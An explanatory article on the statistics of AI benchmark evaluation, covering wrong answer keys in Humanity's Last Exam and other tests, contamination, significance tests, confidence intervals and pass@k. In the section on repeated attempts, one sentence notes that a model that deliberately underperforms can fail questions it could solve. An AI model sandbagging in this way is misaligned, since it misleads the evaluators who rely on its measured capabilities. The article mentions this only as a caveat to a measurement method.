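Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test built by removing questions that models could answer. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted a harder test because leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Experts submitted questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and the submission system tried each one on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A free-form question went forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. The first public release had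 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the set now has 2,500.

The models used to filter the questions scored between 2.7% and 8% when Phan and colleagues ran them on the finished exam. Some of this is the rebound expected from selection bias, and some comes from the filter keeping multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly. The rebound was small, so most of the original failures were repeatable. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

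Scores on the exam rose quickly. In early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. A year later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on the text-only questions for *HLE-Verified*, and it scored 40.4%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because tools help and the text-only questions are a subset, but the increase is far too large for those differences to matter much.

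Humanity's Last Exam therefore consists of questions that were hard for the leading models of late 2024. Finding questions that few current models can solve requires repeating the selection with current models. Other tests become outdated in the same way. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart.

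### How filtering collects wrong keys

A question with a wrong answer key easily passes a filter like this one, because the filter marks a model's correct answer as a failure. About 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, or 19%, passed the filter and went to reviewers. If, for illustration, 4% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and no model happened to give the same wrong answer, all 2,800 would pass and make up about 22% of the questions sent to reviewers.

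The reviewers could have removed these questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each one and were not required to check its accuracy in full.

Published audits of the exam give different error rates, partly because they count different things. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for literature research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own software. It found that the answers to about 29% conflicted with the published literature. The organisers then estimated from their own checks that experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a set from biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed.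 Much of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object.

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so the team corrected fewer than 1,143 answer keys. The model scores they report allow a better estimate. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole text-only set was about 26% of the gain on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change. Some of those changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong keys should be lower.

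One of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the hardware produce slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory. The original answer was defensible for real machines, but the question didn't specify whether it was about theory or real hardware, and a model that gave the textbook answer got no credit under the original answer.

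Correcting such questions raised scores on them by 30 to 40 points. The models kept the same order on the whole text-only set, except that the corrections broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The comparison was very different on the changed questions alone.

| Model | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Whole text-only set, before | Whole text-only set, after |
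|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

Before the corrections, Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.2 on these questions. Afterwards it led by less than three points. The errors therefore matter less for ranking models on the whole exam than for studying the questions that most models fail.

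These gains may be overstated. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models to flag doubtful questions and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. If the models' answers influenced the new keys, models would score higher on the revised questions even where the original key was right.

The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses it instead of the original exam in its index. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on the new set, so models can now solve many of these questions too.

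### Finding wrong keys in the response table

The most direct check is to read every question that almost no model solved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions it reviewed were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

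Reviewers of a large benchmark can use the item-rest correlation to decide which questions to check first. This is the measure from the invented table that compares success on a question with the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a value of 0.84 for one MMLU question across 66 models. A value near zero or below may mean that the answer key is wrong, but it can also come from ambiguous wording or from a question that tests a skill the rest of the benchmark hardly covers.

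The size of an item-rest correlation is hard to interpret when few models solve the question. If only one of *N* models solves it, the correlation equals the number of standard deviations by which that model's score on the other questions exceeds the average, divided by the square root of *N* − 1. A solver two standard deviations above average gives a correlation of 0.46 in a pool of 20 models but only 0.19 in a pool of 114, so a low value is normal for a question with one strong solver in a large pool. The sign is more informative, since a negative value means that the only solver is weaker than average.

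Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more elaborate test, which checks whether models agree with the key more or less often as their ability rises. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three were ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. The other four were preference benchmarks, in which each question shows two or more responses to a prompt and the key marks the best one.

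They describe each question with a curve that gives the chance of agreeing with the key:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the language model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The two-parameter model uses only *a* and *b*. This version adds *c*, the chance of agreement for very weak language models, and *d*, the chance for very strong ones.

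The test has three steps:

1. Estimate every model's ability, using questions on which stronger models generally do better.
2. Fit each question's curve twice with those abilities held fixed, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. With *d* = 1 the curve rises towards certain agreement with the key. With *d* = 0 it falls from *c* to zero as ability increases.
3. Compare how well the two curves explain the recorded answers. If the falling curve does better, flag the question for review.

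This flagged 874 questions. Land and Bikel checked the flags against labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. The next table shows how many of the most suspicious questions had wrong keys according to those labels. It excludes questions with no single best answer.

| Ranked by | Wrong keys in the top 100 | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel's test | 98.0% | 95.0% |
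| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Lowest item-rest correlation | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

The last row ranks questions by how few models agree with the key. Even by this crude measure, nearly three-quarters of the top 200 had wrong keys. Land and Bikel also read the 27 questions on which every model except the reward models (which are trained to score other models' answers) disagreed with the key. They judged 22 of the keys wrong and found that the other five questions had no single best answer. Faulty questions make up a large share of what models still fail on these benchmarks because many of the other questions are easy for current models. The share would probably be much lower in a set of research-level mathematics problems.

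Some of the errors had spread from older tests. In one GSM8K question, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. MMLU-Pro's makers attached the wrong answer letter to a calculus problem when they converted it to a ten-option format, and a later benchmark copied the mistake.

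The 95% figure depends heavily on GPT-5.4's labels. The test flags questions where strong models reject the key, and GPT-5.4, another strong model, then decides whether they were right, so a shared misconception would count as a success for the test. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a shared misconception. Land and Bikel also read every question with a high enough score themselves, except those in GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 had sometimes accepted a key where the choice was a matter of taste.

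When a question is too hard for every model, its correct key can look wrong. Weak models guess and sometimes hit the right answer, while strong models all choose the same attractive wrong option, so agreement with the key falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel found this pattern in GPQA Diamond, whose keys they treated as correct because two independent experts had to confirm each one. Their test flagged six of its 165 questions. They conclude that a flagged question should be reviewed, but that the flag alone should not change the key. This matters most when only one model solved the question, since the key may be right and that model may be the only one that avoided the attractive wrong option.

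The test also misses errors. According to the same labels, about 550 of the unflagged questions (3%) were wrong or had no single best answer, compared with about 700 of the flagged ones, so an unflagged question may still have a faulty key.

The test is less reliable with fewer models. Of its top 100 questions, 97% had wrong keys with 57 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75%. A tester with a handful of models may as well read every question that one model or none solved, starting with those where the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the key. An expert should solve each question before looking at the key or the models' answers.

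### Contamination

Even when the answer key is correct, the only model to solve a question may have seen the answer before. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can explain a rare success on any published question.

A model that agrees with many wrong answers in a benchmark's key that stronger models reject may have learned the key, because getting better at the subject doesn't usually lead a model to those answers. Land and Bikel found one such case among the six reward models they studied. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. Choosing at random between two responses would match about half of them.

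Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The developer trained this model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. Or the developer may have adjusted the model to do well on these benchmarks without training on their questions directly. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. The model could also have learned the same preferences as the people or programs that wrote the keys, such as favoring short answers. The 78% is a good reason to investigate this model's high benchmark scores, but it doesn't prove contamination.

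Private questions give more direct evidence. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept some questions unpublished to check whether models do better on the public ones. A much higher score on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty would suggest that a model had seen the public set. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private test sets in September 2026, partly to stop developers from gaming its index.

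To make it harder for models with web access to look up answers, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. The search models they used were from 2025, so newer ones may find answers that these missed.

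Keeping test questions private can help prevent contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from auditing the answer keys. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness helps on balance, because developers can filter known test questions out of their training data and outsiders can investigate suspicious results. It also accepts compromises such as withholding some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay.

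If a question is already public, the tester can write new versions with different numbers and answers. *VeRA* (2026) generates such versions of competition mathematics problems and uses a program to compute each answer. Experts checked 220 of them and found no errors. But when it made problems harder, 566 of 2,299 candidates (about 25%) failed the first check, and 454 of those were then repaired. The answer key for every harder version therefore needs checking before the tester counts how many models solve it.

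## Testing whether rare successes exceed chance

Even after a tester has checked the run and the answer keys, a rare success can still be luck. If ten identical models attempt every question independently, each with a success probability of 0.1, the chance that exactly one of them solves a given question is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. The response table would show many questions with a lone solver, even though no model is better than any other.

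If ten models guess blindly among four options, each has a 0.25 probability of answering a question correctly. Exactly one model then succeeds on 18.8% of questions, and between one and three succeed on 72%. A multiple-choice test can therefore contain many rarely solved questions even if none of the models knows anything about the subject.

On open-ended questions, blind guesses are almost never right. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the extreme example of a model solving an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. But a single success only rules out blind guessing. If ten models each have a 1% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems, about nine problems will be solved by exactly one model, even though no model is better than the others at any of them. Wang thinks benchmarks of very hard problems have to meet the usual statistical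 standards after the initial surprise.

### The model with the most lone successes

If ten identical models each have a 0.1 probability of answering any given question correctly, each will, on average, be the only one to succeed on about four questions out of 100. The model with the most of these lone successes will typically have about seven. A tester who singles out that model is selecting it partly for luck, and its count should fall back to about four on a fresh run.

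The same selection distorts significance tests. Suppose 39 of the 100 questions were each solved by only one of the ten models, and model A solved nine of those 39. If the models are equally good, each has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that solved any of the 39, and a given model would solve nine or more only 1.3% of the time. That figure applies if the tester chose A before seeing the results. A tester who noticed A because it came top should instead use the chance that at least one of the ten models solves nine or more, which is about 13%.

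Even a convincing result would show only that the models are not all equal. A model that is somewhat better at everything can get many more lone successes than its rivals. If it has a 0.2 chance of answering each question correctly and its nine rivals each have a 0.1 chance, it will average 2.25 times as many lone successes as each rival, without being especially good at any one kind of question.

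Leaderboards have the same problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size for SWE-bench Verified, using results for 173 entries on 500 tasks. In each of 5,000 rounds, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the entries on those tasks. They measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same entry's score on all 500 tasks, and scaled the average gap down to the size of the full benchmark. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.90 points too high. In 2025, 7 of the 13 new record scores on that leaderboard beat the old record by less than that.

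The estimates were larger for smaller benchmarks, at 3.07 and 3.86 points on two with only 50 tasks each. Xu and colleagues also checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction cut this to 0.73. They used recorded answers, so variation between reruns needs a separate assessment.

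### The best model's chance and the pool's chance

An oracle that gets credit whenever any model succeeds benefits from all of these lucky successes. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Teng-Ruei Chen separates two quantities that people often confuse when they read an oracle's score. Let *p*ₘ be the success probability of model *m* on one question. The best single model's success probability is *R*, the largest of the *p*ₘ. The chance that at least one model succeeds is *U*. However the models' successes are related,

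*R* ≤ *U* ≤ min(1, Σ *p*ₘ)

*U* can't be lower than *R*, because a success by the best model already counts. It equals *R* if the other models succeed only when the best one does. It can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, and it reaches that sum (or 1) when the models' successes overlap as little as possible. If the models succeed independently of each other,

*U* = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ₘ)

and the gap *U* − *R* is the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others succeeds. (With one model and *k* independent attempts in place of several models, the same formula gives pass@k.) For the ten identical models, *R* is 0.1 and *U* is 0.651, and no router can recover any of the gap of 0.551.

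Chen calculated these quantities for 11 open models, using 30 recorded answers from each model to each question. The table gives averages over the questions in each test, assuming independence.

| Test | Questions | Best single model for each question (*R*) | At least one model (*U*) | Gap in points | Questions with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 98.980% | 99.351% | 0.371 | 13 |
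| MATH-500 | 500 | 87.713% | 91.255% | 3.542 | 113 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 82.694% | 87.794% | 5.100 | 73 |

Without the independence assumption, the success probabilities are consistent with any gap from zero to 0.473, 4.787 and 7.744 points respectively. The GPQA-Diamond gap also depends on the choice of models. It ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 points when one group of related models was removed at a time.

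The average gaps are small because on most questions at least one model was right all 30 times, which makes the gap zero. On the remaining questions, the gap averages 14 to 16 points. Luck probably matters more in a study of only hard questions than the averages for whole benchmarks suggest.

Measuring the gap requires repeated answers from each model. With one answer per model, as in LLMRouterBench's small-model pool, every estimated probability is 0 or 1, so the estimated gap between *R* and *U* is always zero. Five answers per model gave about two-thirds of the gap that Chen found with 30.

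The 5.1-point gap on GPQA-Diamond also leaves out lucky answers that a model repeats every time, because it counts only luck that changes from one attempt to the next. Repeated lucky answers are more likely when models run with little randomness, as Chen's did. If eleven models each made a fixed but arbitrary choice on every four-option question, at least one would be right every time on 96% of the questions, and the gap would be zero.

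### Comparing two models on the same questions

To compare two models, a tester should give them the same questions and look at those that only one solved. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, describes the standard method, McNemar's exact test. The test drops questions that both models solve or both fail, because those results don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to have been solved by either one.

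Suppose A alone solves five questions and B alone solves one. Six coin tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and 14 of them are at least this lopsided in either direction: seven with five or more heads, and seven with five or more tails. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 14/64, or 0.219, so equal models would produce a split this uneven about 22% of the time. A split of six to none gives 0.031, but five to none gives 0.063. With fewer than six questions that only one model solved, the result can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however one-sided the split. In the invented table at the start, A scored 7 out of 8 and E scored 2, yet the *p*-value is 0.125, because A alone solved six questions and E alone solved one.

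Even with larger sets of hard questions, the difference between two models with similar scores can be too small to distinguish from chance. *DRBENCHER* (2026) has 268 questions that require an AI agent to identify something, look up its properties and calculate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.243). GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, significantly lower than Opus (*p* < 0.001).

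*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on medical examination questions, warns that a significant difference can rest on a handful of questions. One error in the answer key can then change the conclusion. If six questions were answered correctly by A alone and none by B alone, and a corrected key turns one of the six into a success for B alone, the *p*-value rises from 0.031 to 0.219. The *p*-value is also meaningless if the tester chose the questions based on these models' results.

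McNemar's test compares overall success rates, so it can miss specialists entirely. In the invented table, B alone solved two questions and C alone solved two others, which gives a *p*-value of 1 whether or not the models have different strengths. Such a split doesn't prove that they do, because two runs of the same model can also differ this way. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice, rejecting nine the first time and eight the second. Its verdicts matched on only 11 items. It rejected four only in the first run and three only in the second, which could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

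### Confidence intervals for small sets

A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that fit the data. The usual 95% interval for an observed rate *s* on *n* questions is *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). This formula relies on a normal approximation that works for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

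The approximation is least accurate near 0% and 100%, and scores on rarely solved questions are often near 0%. The next table shows four methods applied to a set of 20 questions.

| Method | No successes in 20 | One success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

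Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval, which here starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but wider than necessary. Under all three intervals, a model that failed all 20 questions could still have a success rate of about 16% on questions of this kind.

The same methods work for the five-to-one split. The Clopper–Pearson method puts A's long-run share of the questions that only one of the two models solves between 36% and 99.6%. That range includes 50%, as the *p*-value of 0.219 implies, but it also includes a large advantage for A, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two models are equal. Showing equality takes many questions, even for models that behave very similarly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with compressed versions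 of themselves and estimated that it takes 749 GPQA questions to show that two scores are within two points of each other, almost four times as many as GPQA Diamond contains.

An interval also has to match the claim it supports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the benchmark's own questions, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers, and enough reruns will remove nearly all of it. The interval for similar questions is wider because it must also account for which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. A claim that a model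 can solve problems of a certain kind requires the wider interval.

### Related questions

All of these calculations treat each question as independent evidence. That assumption fails when several questions share a reading passage, translate the same problem or vary its numbers, because a model that gets one right is likely to get the others right too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in a score, with and without accounting for these groups. Accounting for them made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. At the DROP ratio, the 9,622 questions provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

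With a small set of hard questions, the simplest remedy is to count each group of related questions once. If four of the five questions that only A solved are variants of one problem, A's lead over B shrinks to two to one. If a model answers each of 20 questions ten times, the tester should average the ten scores for each question and work with the 20 averages, because the 200 answers are not independent.

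The usual correction for groups also relies on the normal approximation, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues its intervals were again too narrow for small sets. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If ten models are equal and a tester compares all 45 pairs at the 5% threshold, about two pairs will look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equal models on 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs tested as significantly different in 19.2% of the simulations.

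The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and in the same simulations it reduced false alarms to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer than the number of tests, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. In a real comparison of six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, Mandujano Reyes found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after correction by either method.

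The Bonferroni correction makes it hard to detect differences between models on rarely solved questions. For 45 pairs, the threshold is about 0.0011. Even if the same model solves every question that only one of the two solves, the exact test needs 11 such questions to get below that threshold, while a single planned comparison needs six. It therefore helps to decide beforehand which comparisons matter. The written plan for *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* listed 28 comparisons before the main data collection, and the paper reports corrections both for those 28 and for all 40 that it eventually ran.

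The count should include every comparison the tester looked at, even those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free software library for such tests, applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. A paired test might have separated some of these models, but only total scores were available.

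A small benchmark can still rank models that differ enough. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 tasks with repeated runs, and 34 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant after correction with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which is reasonable for choosing candidates for further testing. For a headline claim that one model is better than another, Holm's method is safer because it limits the chance of any false finding.

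### How many questions or reruns a difference needs

When two models each answer every question once, the precision of the comparison depends on the number of questions *n* and the share *d* that exactly one model solves. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, gives a formula for the smallest difference a test is likely to detect. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection, that difference is roughly 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

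| Questions | Only one model solves 10% | Only one model solves 25% | Only one model solves 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 14.0 points | 17.7 points |
| 200 | 6.3 points | 9.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 6.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |

PolyRoute has 322 questions in its main test and uses a stricter threshold of 1%. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of the questions on average, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

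Suppose the five-to-one split reflects the true rate, so that A wins five-sixths of the questions that only one of the two models solves. The exact test then needs about 17 such questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If they make up 15% of the hard set, the set needs about 113 questions. Adding questions that both models always fail doesn't raise the chance of a significant result.

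Reruns can replace some of the questions. Miller gives the number of questions as

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and *K* is the number of answers per question from each model. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies between attempts at the same question. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the models' success probabilities varies across questions. The factor (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is 7.85 for a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detection. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

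Reruns reduce only the σ terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, getting below 6.6 would take more questions, no matter how many reruns were done. Even if answers don't vary between attempts, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions.

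How much reruns help depends on whether variation between attempts or variation between questions is larger. Wang measured both for many model pairs and found that variation between attempts is usually larger, because models of similar overall ability tend to succeed on the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a paired comparison with one answer per question typically needs a gap of about 8 points to be significant. With enough reruns, a gap of 2 to 4 points can be significant. Rarely solved questions may behave differently if the models have different strengths, since the variation between questions (ω²) is then larger.

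Miller advises against switching off a model's randomness to remove the variation between attempts, even though this may take less computation than rerunning the questions. Suppose a model's success probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without randomness, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, and reruns can't reduce it.

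## Using repeated attempts to tell rare success from inability

A model that cannot solve a question fails every attempt at it. A model with a success probability of 0.05 fails 95% of the time, so a single failure hardly helps to tell the two apart. The second model would still fail 20 attempts in a row 36% of the time. Its chance of failing every attempt first drops below 5% at 59 attempts.

### What a run of failures rules out

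If a model's success probability is *p*, it fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound on the model's success probability is the value above which it would fail all *n* attempts less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success probability |
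|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

The bound for 20 failures is lower than the 16.8% upper limit of the earlier Clopper–Pearson interval because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

The attempts have to be independent, with random sampling switched on, and the output limit has to leave room for a full answer. Even then, a model that deliberately underperforms can fail any number of attempts at a question it could solve.

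When only one model has solved a question, the tester should give the solver and the other models the same number of new attempts, and not count the success that prompted the retest. If the solver then passes 12 of 20 and another model fails all 20, the second model's chance of success on each attempt is probably below 14%, and the two models differ on this question. If the solver passes only one of 20, the tester can't tell it apart from a model that passes none.

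### The pass@k estimator

The usual summary of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The tester runs *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two correct answers in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 77.8%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives 67.2%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

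A model's pass@k on a benchmark is its average over the questions, and which model leads can change with *k*. Suppose two models attempt each of ten questions 200 times. Model A is right every time on four questions and never on the other six. Model B is right on ten of its 200 attempts at every question.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

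A is far better for someone who asks once. B has a small chance on everything, which only repeated attempts reveal.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has tested this way of measuring ability. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the model is adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. Afterwards the model usually gets more questions right on its first attempt. The dispute is over whether it has learned to solve new problems or has only become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

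Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models (the versions before the training) overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. The pattern was similar in mathematics, programming and problems with images. One run, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, gave these results on 821 mathematics problems kept out of training:

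| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. The trained models also gave less varied answers, which could by itself lower their scores at large *k*. But when Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, the base model still scored higher at large *k*.

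The obvious objection is that a rare success may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. Language models don't guess every answer with equal probability, but a base model that tries many different answers will get more lucky passes than a trained model that keeps repeating one.

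Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the correct answers to the hardest of these 18, and found at least one with sound working for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. These numbers are tiny, and the programming results are better evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

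Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a pass only if the answer was correct and a judge model accepted the reasoning. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME up to *k* = 1,024. So guessing probably accounts for part of the base models' lead in mathematics, though it can't easily explain the programming results.

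### Why training may miss the hardest problems

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this training might add little. A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 96% of groups of eight answers contain no success. Training therefore mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds fairly often.

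The same reasoning implies that training can add something when successes are rare but not too rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this in an artificial world with very small models (up to 85 million parameters). Whether a model learned a new action depended on the expected number of groups containing a success that used that action.

Results on larger models are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that Qwen3-14B had rarely solved, that model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

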